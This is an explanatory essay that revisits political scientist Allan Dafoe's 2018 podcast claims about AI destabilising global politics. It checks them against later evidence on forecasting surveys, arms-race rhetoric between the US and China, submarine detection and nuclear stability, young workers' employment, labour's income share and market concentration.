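# Allan Dafoe's 2018 expectations of how AI could destabilise global politics

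## What Dafoe said in 2018 and how soon he expected it

Allan Dafoe is a political scientist who works on AI governance, meaning the norms, policies, laws and institutions that shape how people build and use artificial intelligence. On 18 May 2018 the careers charity 80,000 Hours released a podcast interview with him, Wiblin and Harris's *Allan Dafoe on trying to prepare the world* (2018), in which he argued that AI could upset world politics even if the technology stopped improving. He was then director of the Center for the Governance of AI at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. Much of the interview is advice for listeners who want to join the field, so he covers the dangers quickly and gives little evidence for each.

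Dafoe studied war before he turned to AI. At Yale, according to the Oxford Martin School's profile *Allan Dafoe*, he worked on peace between great powers and on reputation and honour as motives for fighting. His master's thesis was about technological determinism, the idea that technology shapes society more than the reverse. One of his cases was Japan, whose rulers kept the country closed until American warships arrived. Dafoe concluded that military and economic competition limits what a society can choose for itself, and much of what he says about AI draws on the same idea. In a 2017 talk in Boston, he said that a few enormous wars account for most battle deaths, so a very unlikely war can matter more than the common kind. He used to end chats about AI by reassuring friends that machines still lost at the board game Go. Then in 2016 AlphaGo, a program by the AI company DeepMind, beat the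 champion Lee Sedol, and Dafoe contacted the Future of Humanity Institute. He now works for Google DeepMind.

The interview was recorded about six months before it was published. Dafoe mentions that he has just come from lunch after his talk at EA Global London, a conference for the effective altruism movement. The Centre for Effective Altruism's *EA Global* page places that event at Imperial College London on 3–5 November 2017, and Dafoe lists his appearance there in *Select Recorded Talks*. The full days of the programme were the Saturday and Sunday, so the recording very probably dates from 4 or 5 November. Dafoe also says he is just back from the inaugural meeting of the Partnership on AI, a body of companies and civil society groups. This fits a 2017 date, since the Partnership on AI's *Building a Community of Practice* places its second annual meeting in November 2018. "Today's AI"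 in the interview therefore means the AI of late 2017, when face recognition and targeted advertising were in wide use and OpenAI had not yet released its first GPT language model.

### The claim about frozen technology

Wiblin asked what Dafoe would say to people who think superintelligence is far off or harmless. Dafoe talked instead about transformative AI, meaning AI that could radically disrupt wealth, power or world order, whether or not it matches humans at everything. His easy answer was that policy effort should be spread across a range of risks, including any large one that nobody can confidently rule out.

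His bolder answer was a thought experiment. Stop all scientific improvement in algorithms. Stop Moore's law, the long trend towards more transistors on each chip. Allow only more data, more sensors and more computers, which in practice means more chips of the kind that already exist. Even then, he said, one could already see "some extreme systemic risks that could emerge from AI". He gave four:

- Industry's use of existing AI could cause mass unemployment and inequality.
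- A few companies could come to hold AI services worldwide, and other countries could answer with economic nationalism, which means protecting and building up their own firms at the expense of open trade.
- Sensors and recognition software could let a state watch everyone, and armed robots could fire on crowds where soldiers would refuse.
- Better analysis of satellite and undersea data could expose hidden nuclear missiles and so weaken strategic stability, the condition in which no nuclear power gains by striking first because the other side could still retaliate.

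Wiblin and Harris list five dangers in their show notes because they count autonomous weapons and surveillance separately. Most of the dangers are what researchers now call structural risks, which come from the situation in which people use a technology, such as rivalry between states. All of them could arise even if the machines worked properly and no criminals used them.

Dafoe thought AI was harder to govern than nuclear power for two reasons. First, it is a general-purpose technology, which changes most sectors of an economy as electricity did, so the reward for developing it is far larger than for nuclear power. Second, it is dual-use, meaning it has both civilian and harmful or military uses, and a system built for a harmless task can often do a dangerous one. He also worried about race dynamics, in which companies or states are tempted to give up safety for the advantage of being ahead.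 He warned that loose talk of an arms race, in which states compete in military capability and react to what they believe about each other, could help start one.

Dafoe described most of these risks tentatively. He introduced the risks to jobs and markets with "it's plausible that", and the nuclear one with "it may be that". He was firmer about surveillance, and did not think it would be hard to build a full system for monitoring the public. *Governing the AI Revolution*, his slides for a machine-learning conference at around the same time, lists as the first common misunderstanding the belief that anyone who attends to a risk must think it probable.

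The freeze is also stricter in the interview than elsewhere. The slides refer to "near-term AI", and the abstract of *Governing the AI Revolution*, his January 2018 CISAC talk at Stanford, attributes nearly the same dangers to "existing and soon-to-exist capabilities", which allows for some further progress. Even in the interview, he says a little later that the problems arise "mostly" with 2017 AI. He seems to have been describing ways things could go wrong, not forecasting that they would. That makes his claim hard to refute but also weakens it, since a great many things are plausible.

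### The only numbers he gave

Dafoe's answer on timing was "basically, we don't know". The probabilities in the interview come from a survey he had helped to run. Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017), in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, contacted all 1,634 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences in 2015. In May and June 2016, 352 of them (21%) replied. The main question was when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, which the survey team called high-level machine intelligence and Dafoe calls human-level. Each respondent gave three points on a curve of probability against time. The team fitted a smooth curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves, which gave a 10% chance within nine years and a 50% chance within 45. Dafoe rounded the first figure to about 10% in ten years and added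 about 30% in 25, which he thought high enough to take seriously.

Small changes in wording shifted these figures a lot. When Grace and colleagues asked a different subset of respondents when machines would be able to do every occupation, rather than every task, the point at which they gave even odds moved from 45 years away to 122. The gap makes little sense, since a machine that can do every task can do every job. Estimates also varied by where respondents had studied. Those who had studied in Asia expected human-level machines in 30 years, and those who had studied in North America expected them in 74.

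The type of average also matters, and Dafoe was careless about it. He said that one could take "the average or the median", but only the average gives his 10%. The fuller results of AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) show that people asked when the chance would reach 10% gave a median of 15 years, while those asked for the probability within ten years gave a median of 1%. A minority who gave very early dates pull the average up. The 1% median is a tenth of the figure Dafoe used, though it may still justify research when the stakes are this high.

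In the Boston talk, Dafoe said that a 10–20% chance within 10 to 20 years seemed right to him on reflection, and not only because the surveyed researchers had said so. He also warned Wiblin that people who build AI are not necessarily experts at forecasting it. He repeated the warning in his August 2018 research agenda, *AI Governance* (Dafoe, 2018), and noted that nobody had shown the respondents' probabilities to be well calibrated. He was right to be wary. The researchers' median guess was that AI would take 34 years, until about 2050, to match the best entrants in the Putnam, a very hard undergraduate mathematics contest, but AI systems were scoring at that level by the end of 2025.

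Later surveys have mostly given earlier dates. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) surveyed researchers in late 2019, and they gave much the same date as in 2016. Those who had answered both times moved from 2062 to 2076, but the group was too small for the shift to mean much. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that the date then became 13 years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. The newest figures, in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), come from a Forecasting Research Institute panel that answered in April and May 2026.

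| Asked in | What machines must be able to do | Even chance by |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Every task, better and more cheaply than human workers | 2061 |
| 2016 (other wording) | Every occupation, better and more cheaply | 2138 |
| 2019 | Every or almost every task that humans do now | 2060 |
| 2023 | Every task, as in 2016 | 2047 |
| 2026 | At least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, better than a 90th-percentile professional, at no more than five times the human cost | 2050, if it comes before 2100 |

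The last row sets an easier target than the others, because it leaves out physical work and the machine may cost more than the person. The forecast is also conditional. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists and, if so, a 25% chance of this by 2039. Multiplying the two medians is crude, but it gives about 20% by 2039, 13 years after the panel answered. Dafoe's figures imply something like 14% over 13 years, for a harder target, so the panel of 2026 is not much bolder than he was in 2017.

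The panel's forecast may again be too slow. The Forecasting Research Institute also asked for the length of the longest software task, measured by the time a human expert needs, that AI would complete with 80% reliability by the end of 2026. The median expert said 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, the testing organisation METR put a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3 hours and 6 minutes. Other groups expect much earlier dates. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* examines a survey in which half of the respondents expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030. The respondents' median forecasts for tests of AI research skill in 2025 were mostly accurate. However, they were self-selected and many were already worried about AI, so their date is no more authoritative than the panel's.

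### Why progress might be sudden

Dafoe gave separate arguments for why the change could come faster than trends suggest. He said this had happened before, and his first example was AlphaGo. Its success surprised the world because DeepMind had put a lot of talent and resources into Go without outsiders realising it, not necessarily because of a technical breakthrough. His second example was Frostbite, an old Atari game. Programs could barely play it from 2013 to the middle of 2015, and extending that trend would have put human-level play between 2050 and 2100. By the end of 2015 programs had passed human level. He granted that progress on other games had been steadier, so Frostbite shows that a jump can happen but gives little evidence of how often.

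The rest of his case is about what he called overhang: a stock of something useful that lies idle until a missing piece arrives. In the agenda Dafoe put this as a formula. Let progress depend on the scarcest of three inputs,

f(X, Y, Z) = min(X, Y, Z),

where X might be algorithms, Y data and Z computing power. If X = 0 while Y and Z both equal 1, progress is 0. Raise X to 1 and progress leaps to 1, though nothing else has changed. An observer who watched only the results would have seen no warning.

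He saw three such stocks. The first was hardware. If the algorithm for general intelligence turned out to run on a laptop, the world already had many millions of laptops. The second was ideas that researchers had missed. His example came from DeepMind, where Bellemare and colleagues had worked on programs that learn by estimating future reward. These programs usually track only the average reward they expect, but the DeepMind team tracked the whole spread of possible rewards. By Dafoe's account, this helped more than any other change to the algorithms in many months, though anyone could have thought of it. The third was text, because the internet held textbooks, history and strategy that no machine could yet make sense of.

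His last argument concerned the cost of training a system compared with the cost of running it. Training, he said, takes millions of times more computing power. Suppose that the ratio is 10 million, so that training occupies machines with 10 million times the power that one finished copy needs. When training ends, the owner can turn the same machines over to running copies:

10,000,000 units of computing power ÷ 1 unit per copy = 10,000,000 copies.

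The world would go from no such systems to 10 million almost at once. This calculation is correct only if both figures are rates of computation per second. If the ratio compares the total computation in a 30-day training run with the total in one hour of use, the training total was spread over 720 hours. The same machines can then run only about 14,000 copies at a time, which is still a lot of new workers to get in a month.

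Dafoe's argument about text has held up best. Developers trained language models on exactly the stock of writing he described, and the models gained a wide range of skills from it. He had the order wrong, though, because he imagined a machine that could already converse at a high intellectual level and would then read the internet. Language models learned to converse by reading it. The argument about copies has broadly held up, since a company can serve a trained model to millions of people at once, although newer models that work through a problem at length use far more computing per answer. The argument about hardware has held up worst. No algorithm turned the world's idle laptops into general intelligence, and the leading companies had to build huge data centres instead. The argument about missed ideas is harder to judge, because a good idea nearly always looks obvious afterwards.

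### Three tests for the four risks

Dafoe spoke of what was plausible, so neither a decade without such outcomes nor a single bad news story would settle whether he was right. It is more informative to ask whether an outcome occurred, whether it occurred by the mechanism he gave, and whether AI at the level of 2017 was enough to cause it. A rise in unemployment that follows a recession, for example, would not count in his favour, because the mechanism would be different.

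The third test is the hardest to apply because AI kept advancing after 2017. Harm from a system built in 2025 cannot confirm that frozen technology would have been enough. Only harm from tools of the earlier period can do that, and face recognition is the obvious candidate. The 2017 cutoff is also less clear than it sounds. Researchers at Google published the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, in June 2017, five months before Dafoe spoke, and his thought experiment allows feeding an existing design more data on more computers. A defender could therefore count the early text generators as 2017 technology at a larger scale. That argument does not cover the agents of 2026, which also depend on training methods that researchers worked out years after the interview.

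## AI arms races and nuclear stability

Wiblin asked Dafoe whether "arms race" was the right way to think about competition in AI. Dafoe thought people often used the phrase loosely, to mean a contest to hire scarce researchers or the non-military rivalry between companies such as Google and Facebook.

Dafoe was more worried about what would happen if governments took the phrase "arms race" literally. A state that does not think AI matters much for war can still join a race if it believes its rival thinks AI is decisive, because such a rival may take risks to get ahead. The rival can reason the same way, so two governments could end up racing although neither wanted to. Dafoe therefore warned against careless talk of an arms race.

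### Putin's remark and the press

His example was Vladimir Putin's remark to schoolchildren on 1 September 2017 that whoever leads in AI will rule the world. Dafoe pointed out that this was not Russian policy. Putin seemed to be improvising at a televised event where students showed him their science projects. News agencies quoted only that line, and people who work on national security took it seriously. Horowitz's *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018), an article in a security journal, opens with the remark. Dafoe added that Putin had also promised to give Russia's AI away, and he agreed with Wiblin that the press had mostly ignored this.

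Dafoe was only partly right about the coverage. The Associated Press' *Vladimir Putin says the leader in artificial intelligence 'will be the ruler'* (2017) includes Putin's promise to share and his view that a monopoly would be "strongly undesirable". The headline left both out, and Fortune (2017) complained that more excitable outlets had presented the remark as a Russian plan to take over the world. Dafoe also recalled Putin warning that a race would be dangerous, but in the news reports Putin objects to a monopoly, as one would expect from the leader of a country that is behind in AI.

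The event was also less innocent than Dafoe made it sound. In the same Associated Press story, Putin predicts that drones will fight future wars and that the side whose drones lose will have to surrender. The Kremlin's *National open lesson Russia Focused on the Future* (2017) records him telling the pupils in his opening remarks that competition between countries is fierce and that Russia must advance to keep its sovereignty. He may have improvised the line about AI, but it was consistent with his other remarks that day.

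### How a headline could change a decision

A small example shows when Dafoe's argument works. The example is not his, and the numbers are arbitrary. Two rival states each choose whether to develop AI carefully or fast, and each gets the following payoff:

| | Rival is careful | Rival is fast |
|---|---|---|
| Careful | 4 | 0 |
| Fast | 3 | 2 |

Let p be the probability, in one state's judgement, that its rival will be careful. That state can then expect

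careful: 4p + 0(1 − p) = 4p
fast: 3p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + p.

Care is the better choice when p is above 2/3, because 4p is then greater than 2 + p. A state that puts p at 0.8 expects 3.2 from care and 2.8 from speed, so it chooses care. Then an alarming headline lowers its p to 0.6. Care is now worth 2.4 and speed 2.6, so the state speeds up, although its rival has done nothing. If the rival reads the same headline and reasons the same way, both go fast and each gets 2 instead of 4. Each can then point to the other's speed as proof that it was right to worry.

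This depends on the payoff for being fast against a careful rival. Suppose it is 5 instead of 3, because the winner gains lasting dominance. Going fast is then better whether the rival is careful (5 against 4) or fast (2 against 0), so reassurance doesn't help. Talk can therefore start a race only between states that would be content to go slowly together. Talk can also change how governments see the payoffs. If it convinces a government that the first country with human-level AI will dominate for good, that government will see the payoff as 5 rather than 3.

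### Whether there is a race

By the usual definition in the study of war, there was no AI arms race in 2021. *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (Scharre 2021) used Michael Wallace's definition, in which two rival states raise military spending abnormally fast because of each other. Military spending normally grows 4–5% a year after inflation, but in an arms race it grows by more than 10% and sometimes by as much as 25%. Scharre cited an estimate that the US military spent $5 billion on AI research and development in 2020, about 0.7% of its budget. He also argued that AI is a general-purpose technology, not a weapon.

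The Pentagon's budget request for AI rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, or about 31% a year, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, but it was still a tiny part of the defence budget. The 2021 figure is far below Scharre's, presumably because the two counts include different things. China does not publish what its armed forces spend on AI. Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, told a congressional subcommittee that China was spending three times more than the US on AI, but his company was selling AI services to the Pentagon.

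Wallace's test has a weakness here because he designed it for things like battleships, which only governments buy. American companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres that could also serve the armed forces, and none of this counts as military spending. Scharre replies that most private investment is not in weapons. This is true, but a state can gain military capability from a dual-use technology without paying for it through its military budget.

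Scharre called the competition a security dilemma, in which a state makes itself safer by means that make others less safe. Like Dafoe, he feared that armies would skip tests if they believed they were in a race. Under deadline pressure, the developers of the V-22 Osprey aircraft ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of an aerodynamic problem that later caused a crash that killed 19 people. According to Lawfare, the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, has since said that military AI will be a race and that moving too slowly is riskier than "imperfect alignment", meaning AI that does not quite do what people want.

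Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, argues against the idea of an AI race on different grounds. He says a race needs at least two competitors trying to win (*The Most Dangerous Fiction*, 2025, in a passage reproduced in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, 2025). He thinks the contest to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match people at most mental tasks, is mainly between American companies. In The Wire China, he and Kristy Loke say that China's leaders want AI to raise productivity and move the economy away from cheap exports, and that there is no sign of a crash programme to build AGI.

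Chinese policy mostly supports him. An article in Transformer found no mention of AGI in the AI+ Initiative, China's main AI strategy. In its five-year plan of March 2026, the government says only that China will explore ways to develop AGI, and it has not gathered the country's chips into one project. In October 2026, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung judged in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that China did not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. These sources are not fully independent, since the Transformer article draws on a paper its author co-wrote with Ó hÉigeartaigh. Published plans would also not reveal a secret programme. And China may be holding back because it lacks advanced chips, in which case it could start racing once it has enough of them.

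The opposite view is official policy in Washington. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) has "Winning the Race" in its title and treats technological dominance as a matter of national security. The best argument for this view comes from Scharre's own history of the industrial revolution, and it does not require China to be pursuing AGI. In 1790 China had about a third of the world's manufacturing and Europe about a quarter. By 1900 Europe had 62% and China 6%, and by 1914 Europeans occupied or controlled over 80% of the world's land. China lost badly even though it had never entered the race. If AI matters as much as steam power did, coming second could be disastrous whatever the leader intends.

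In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted China's access to advanced chips and the equipment for making them, partly because officials feared that the first country to reach AGI would gain an irreversible lead. The Trump administration still spoke of a race but disagreed about the controls. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, argued that it was better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than for China to learn to make its own. A government that expected AGI to give the winner a permanent lead would be unlikely to want to sell its rival the means to build it, so Sacks's policy looks more like serious competition for customers than an arms race.

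A third view is that the rivals will hold each other back. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with mutual assured destruction between nuclear powers. They argue that no great power would let a rival build an AI that could dominate it. It would first spy on the project, then secretly corrupt the training, then launch cyberattacks on the data centre's power or cooling, and as a last resort bomb it. The builder could not easily hide the project, because an underground data centre would take three to five times as long to build. They conclude that these threats would deter everyone from trying for a monopoly, without a treaty. In the example above, the threat of sabotage would bring the 5 back below 4, so being careful could again be the better choice.

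The idea is clever, but a dangerous training run is harder to recognise than a nuclear attack. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves say that deciding where to draw the line is one of the hard problems. Rendall and colleagues doubt that cyberattacks would be enough, and find it hard to imagine the US or China going to war with a nuclear power over activity that looks harmless. The threat could also backfire. According to an article for the Lowy Institute, if the first to succeed wins everything, each side will be tempted to launch an unsafe system before the other can. The chip controls are the closest thing to this strategy that the US has openly tried, and they slow a rival down without attacking anything.

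### Whether talk caused the rivalry

Transformer traces American fears of an AI race to the plan that China's government published in July 2017, which set a goal of leading the world in AI by 2030. Putin's remark, which came later and unlike the plan was not official policy, probably had little to do with those fears.

A better example of what Dafoe feared comes from the same year. Sam Altman of OpenAI told US intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that his company needed billions in government money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended that America start its own Manhattan Project to build AGI. Such talk had effects in China too. Samm Sacks, a researcher at the think tank New America, was at a conference in Shanghai when the White House released its plan.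 A Chinese participant there said that the plan's opening line, about a race for global dominance, made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety rules. By September 2026 President Donald Trump was saying much the same thing as Putin had, and Rendall and colleagues quote him as saying "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

However, the view of history in Dafoe's thesis suggests that the rivalry would have come anyway. When he returned to 80,000 Hours in 2025, he argued that military and economic competition forces people to adopt technologies. If one group gains an advantage from a technology, the others must eventually adopt it or lose their resources to that group. He was answering critics of technological determinism, who said that a technology only creates an option and that people choose whether to take it.

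Japan was again his clearest case. By Dafoe's account, its rulers gave up firearms so completely during more than two centuries of isolation that the skill of making them died out. He overstates this, since Japanese smiths kept making matchlock guns. In 1853 the American naval officer Matthew Perry arrived with steamships that could move against the wind. He demonstrated his cannons, gave the Japanese white flags to raise when they wanted the shelling to stop, and said he would return in a year with more ships. About 15 years of upheaval followed, and a new government set out to learn everything it could from the West. Wiblin added that Japan could hold out for so long only because it was an island.

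The two arguments are more compatible than they first seem. Dafoe said in 2025 that competition works largely through fear, because states adopt a technology before anyone beats them with it. They have to guess what their rivals will do, and what people say affects those guesses. Japan's rulers did not have to guess, because the warships were in the bay, whereas American officials had a Chinese plan, some forecasts and heavy lobbying by companies that wanted money or lighter regulation. Dafoe also granted that military competition has declined a lot in modern times, which leaves states more choice than Japan had.

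Competition alone is enough to explain the race between companies, which would be hurrying to beat each other even if nobody had mentioned China. Talk of a race probably played a larger part in turning this into a contest between governments and persuading American politicians that safety rules were not essential. That talk had some basis, since the two countries were already rivals and China had said it wanted to lead.

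### Finding submarines and mobile missiles

Dafoe thought AI could undermine nuclear stability even without an AI arms race, by exposing weapons that would otherwise survive a first strike. Submarines and truck-mounted missiles are safer than fixed silos because they are harder to find. He thought satellite data, undersea data and even the social media activity of people connected with the forces might help AI locate most of them. Hypersonic missiles would also leave leaders less time to decide whether to retaliate. A country that expects to lose its weapons in a first strike has a reason to fire early in a crisis, perhaps on a false alarm.

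Simple arithmetic shows why submarines have been so reassuring. Suppose a country has ten at sea and an enemy has a 90% chance of finding each one, independently of the rest. The chance that it finds all ten is

0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35,

so at least one survives about 65% of the time. One is enough to deter most attackers, since a single submarine can carry dozens of warheads. Now suppose that the 90% is the chance of a single breakthrough that reveals the whole fleet. The chance that any submarine survives drops to 10%, and building more of them does not help. What would threaten deterrence most is therefore a method that works on every submarine at once.

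Keir Lieber and Daryl Press had made the wider case earlier in 2017, in *The New Era of Counterforce*. Countries protect nuclear weapons mainly by hardening them, for example in concrete silos, or by hiding them. Lieber and Press argued that more accurate missiles were defeating hardening and better sensors were defeating hiding. There was some precedent for the second claim, because the US Navy had tracked many Soviet submarines during the Cold War with microphones on the seabed.

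One reason for doubt is that submarines are physically hard to detect. Light and radar barely penetrate seawater, so searchers rely mainly on sound, and the newest submarines are very quiet. Software can pick a faint signal out of noise, but only if the sensors have recorded it. A sighting also goes out of date quickly, because a submarine moving at a slow 9 kilometres an hour can be anywhere within about 220 kilometres a day later, an area larger than England. An attacker would have to follow the whole fleet continuously and destroy it almost at once.

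Trucks on land are a more plausible target for the AI of 2017. Satellites photograph far more ground than human analysts can examine, and image-recognition software is good at finding vehicles in pictures. The trucks' owners can still hide them in tunnels, use decoys, or move them when no satellite is overhead. Ordinary long-range missiles already fly at hypersonic speed. The newer missiles called "hypersonic" give less warning mainly because they fly lower, so ground radar detects them later.

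Recent writers still disagree, but their disagreement is about what future AI might do. Hendrycks and colleagues list a "transparent ocean", in which submarines can no longer hide, among the superweapons that AI could make possible. The political scientist James Fearon, in RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), defends the older view that nuclear deterrence is robust. According to Rendall and colleagues, he thinks countermeasures could defeat such methods and even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome these countermeasures. No navy has publicly shown that it can find most of a rival's missile submarines. The United States and Britain, which know a lot about hunting them, are building new ones to last for decades. Dafoe's claim that 2017 technology might be enough looks wrong for submarines so far, though navies would keep a breakthrough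 secret.

A false belief could still be dangerous, for much the same reason as in an arms race. Rendall and colleagues note that a state that fears a first strike may be quick to fire in a crisis, even if the fear is unjustified. Dafoe also wrote in his 2018 agenda that AI could make a crisis escalate faster than people can manage. Several governments have given assurances that humans will stay in charge of nuclear launches, but Rendall and colleagues doubt that every nuclear power would keep to this. The Soviet Union built the "dead hand" system to automate part of the decision to retaliate, and a weaker state that thought it was losing ground might want a similar one.

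## Jobs, dominant companies and surveillance

Dafoe's other three risks could arise without conflict between states. In each, AI gives more power to people who already have a lot of it, whether they own businesses or run governments.

### Jobs and workers' share of income

In the Wiblin and Harris interview, Dafoe didn't say how existing AI would lead to mass unemployment and inequality. He went further in his agenda, where he called rising inequality very likely and expected labour's share of income to fall. The usual reasoning is that when a machine can do a worker's tasks for less, money that used to pay wages goes to the machine's owner.

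Machines can destroy many jobs in one occupation without causing mass unemployment, as long as the people who lose them soon find others. Suppose that each month a share s of people with jobs lose them and a share f of unemployed people find work. The unemployment rate u settles where the two flows are equal, s(1 − u) = fu, which gives

u = s / (s + f).

If s is 1.2% and f is 28.8%, unemployment is 4%. It would rise to 7.7% if AI either doubled the rate at which people lose jobs or halved the rate at which they find them. Unemployment could therefore nearly double if employers hired less, even if they dismissed no more people than before.

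There are good reasons to doubt that the AI of 2017 could do this. After earlier waves of technology, people stayed in work and real wages rose, because people could move to tasks that the machines couldn't do. Cheaper work can also create more demand for it. If AI halves the time programmers need to write software, and the lower price leads customers to order three times as much, programmers work 50% more hours. If customers order only 20% more, hours fall by 40%. These reasons would be much weaker if machines could do every new job too, but Dafoe was talking about narrow systems.

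The best evidence of displacement concerns young Americans. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen's *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025) used records from ADP, the largest payroll software provider in the United States, to track employment after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. It ranked occupations by exposure, meaning how many of their tasks a language model could help to automate. By September 2025, employment of workers aged 22–25 in the more exposed occupations had fallen 16% relative to the less exposed ones, after allowing for firm-wide changes.

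For their August 2026 update, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2026), they had data to June 2026 on 3.5 to 5 million workers a month. They also switched to a simpler measure. Employment of 22–25-year-olds had fallen by about 11% in the most exposed two-fifths of occupations and risen by about 10% in the rest. If the first group had kept pace with the second, it would have grown by 10% too, so the shortfall is

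1 − 0.89/1.10 ≈ 19%.

The gap was 15% by the same measure in July 2025, so it is widening. Older workers show no comparable gap. The losses come from reduced hiring, not dismissals, and are mostly in occupations where people use AI to do a task for them rather than to help them do it.

Kaymak (2026), in *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI*, found much the same thing by looking at the unemployed. Since late 2022, unemployment has risen more in occupations exposed to AI, especially among the young. People in these occupations are not losing their jobs any faster (s in the formula has not risen), but they are taking longer to find new ones (f has fallen).

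Brynjolfsson and his co-authors do not claim to have shown that AI is the cause. The gap shrinks when they account for the education each occupation requires, and some of the divergence began before ChatGPT. The gap is also larger among ADP's clients, which tend to be bigger firms, than in national surveys. They add in their summary of the update, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), that estimates which allow for overall hiring at each firm have become more sensitive to how they set up the analysis. In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) found no jump in graduate unemployment in the summer of 2026. Counting graduates who wanted a job but had stopped looking added nearly two percentage points to the rate, but this wider measure showed no significant rise either.

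None of this has yet led to mass unemployment. In the ADP data, employment rose by about 6% overall between November 2022 and June 2026, and by 4% in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI. The Yale Budget Lab's *Evaluating the Impact of AI on the Labor Market* (2025) found that the mix of occupations was changing slightly faster than in the past, but that this had started before AI tools were widespread. It also found no visible relation between exposure to AI and employment or unemployment. The Budget Lab repeated the analysis in October 2026 and again found no clear link, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026).

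American unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, down from 4.5% a year earlier, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026). The number of unemployed people fell by about 0.9 million over the year, but the labour force shrank by 1 million, as Rainey noted in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (2026). The number of people in work therefore did not rise and may have fallen slightly. Even so, there is no sign of a large hidden group of displaced workers. Only 328,000 people had given up looking for work because they believed there were no jobs for them, and that number was falling.

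Dafoe's expectation about labour's share of income looks better. In American businesses outside farming, the share was 66.2% in late 1960 and has mostly been 54–57% since 2010 (Phillips, *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*, 2026). It fell to 52.8% in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest since records began in 1947 (Roytburg, *Workers’ share of America’s income is at a record low*, 2026). On a broader measure that covers the whole economy, 2026 may be the only year since 1929 in which workers get less than half of the country's income (Main Street Independent, *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter*, 2026).

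Most of the fall since 1960 happened before AI could have had much effect. Scheid (2026) attributes the recent part partly to the adoption of AI, but the economist Gregory Daco told Roytburg that the productivity gains behind it came from a decade of ordinary automation and from companies holding down costs after the pandemic. Daco's explanation fits the timing better, though AI could still push the share down further. If AI caused the displacement among young workers, it did so through language models far more capable than anything companies were using in 2017.

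### Whether a few companies would dominate

Dafoe also thought that AI might be a natural global oligopoly, a market in which a few companies can keep out everyone else. One reason was that digital services are expensive to create but cost almost nothing to supply to one more customer. If a service costs $1 billion a year to develop, a company with 100 million users needs to recover $10 from each, while a rival with 10 million needs to recover $100.

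The other reason was that users supply data, the data improve the product, and the better product attracts more users. A newcomer starts with a worse product and has too few users to collect the data that would improve it. Dafoe named Facebook, Google and Amazon as companies that were already very hard to compete with in their main business.

Dafoe thought such markets could turn countries away from free trade. Free trade is usually defended on the grounds that each country gains by buying what others make more cheaply, but this argument is weaker when one foreign company takes all the profit and nobody can enter later. Suppose a company would earn 100 if it had the world market to itself, but two companies would lose 5 each. If one government promises its company a subsidy of 10, that company will make money even if a foreign rival enters, so the rival stays out and the home country collects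 the 100. If the rival's government does the same, both companies enter and each country loses 5. Dafoe's precedents were oil, cars and commercial aircraft, industries in which governments had built up national champions. He said China was already doing this in AI by keeping American companies out and growing its own.

China was a weak example. Its government blocked American internet companies largely to control what its citizens could read, and began doing so well before anyone thought of AI as a strategic industry. The policy did protect Chinese companies from competition, but it would probably have existed without AI.

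The data loop has been a poor predictor of success in the most important AI products. In 2022 Google had more data about its users than almost any other company, and OpenAI had hardly any consumer business. OpenAI still got ahead with ChatGPT, because developers could train a language model mostly on public text instead of user data. Data also have diminishing returns, since a system learns much less from the millionth example of a common request than from the first thousand. The loop may be stronger for search and advertising, where the data companies need are records of what people click on.

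The cost of computing turned out to be the larger barrier. Roytburg reports that America's net imports of the large computers used for AI rose from about $50 billion a year through 2023 to a rate of $450 billion a year by the summer of 2026. Very few companies can afford enough of these computers to train a leading model. Supply is even more concentrated. Nvidia designs most of the chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all of the most advanced ones, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google run most of the world's rented computing. These companies dominate mainly because fixed costs are large and their technical skill is hard to copy. Dafoe did mention sources of increasing returns other than data, so this fits his argument about costs better than his argument about data.

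Models themselves are harder to monopolise, because some developers publish the trained weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. Anyone with enough hardware can then run the model without paying its developer. In October 2025, for example, Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, said that the company relied heavily on Qwen, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, because it was good, fast and cheap. Customers would not have such an easy alternative under a lasting oligopoly in AI services. But the best Chinese open-weight models are some months behind the leading American models, and a company that downloads one still has to buy or rent chips to run it.

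The US response to Chinese AI has been closer to what Dafoe had in mind. In June 2025 members of both parties in Congress introduced a bill to bar federal agencies from using Chinese AI in most cases, and a month later the White House's AI Action Plan called for leading American open models. Congress had already set aside $39 billion in the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 to subsidise chip factories in the United States, and in August 2025 the government agreed to take a stake of about 10% in the chipmaker Intel. Export controls on chips are part of the same move away from free trade.

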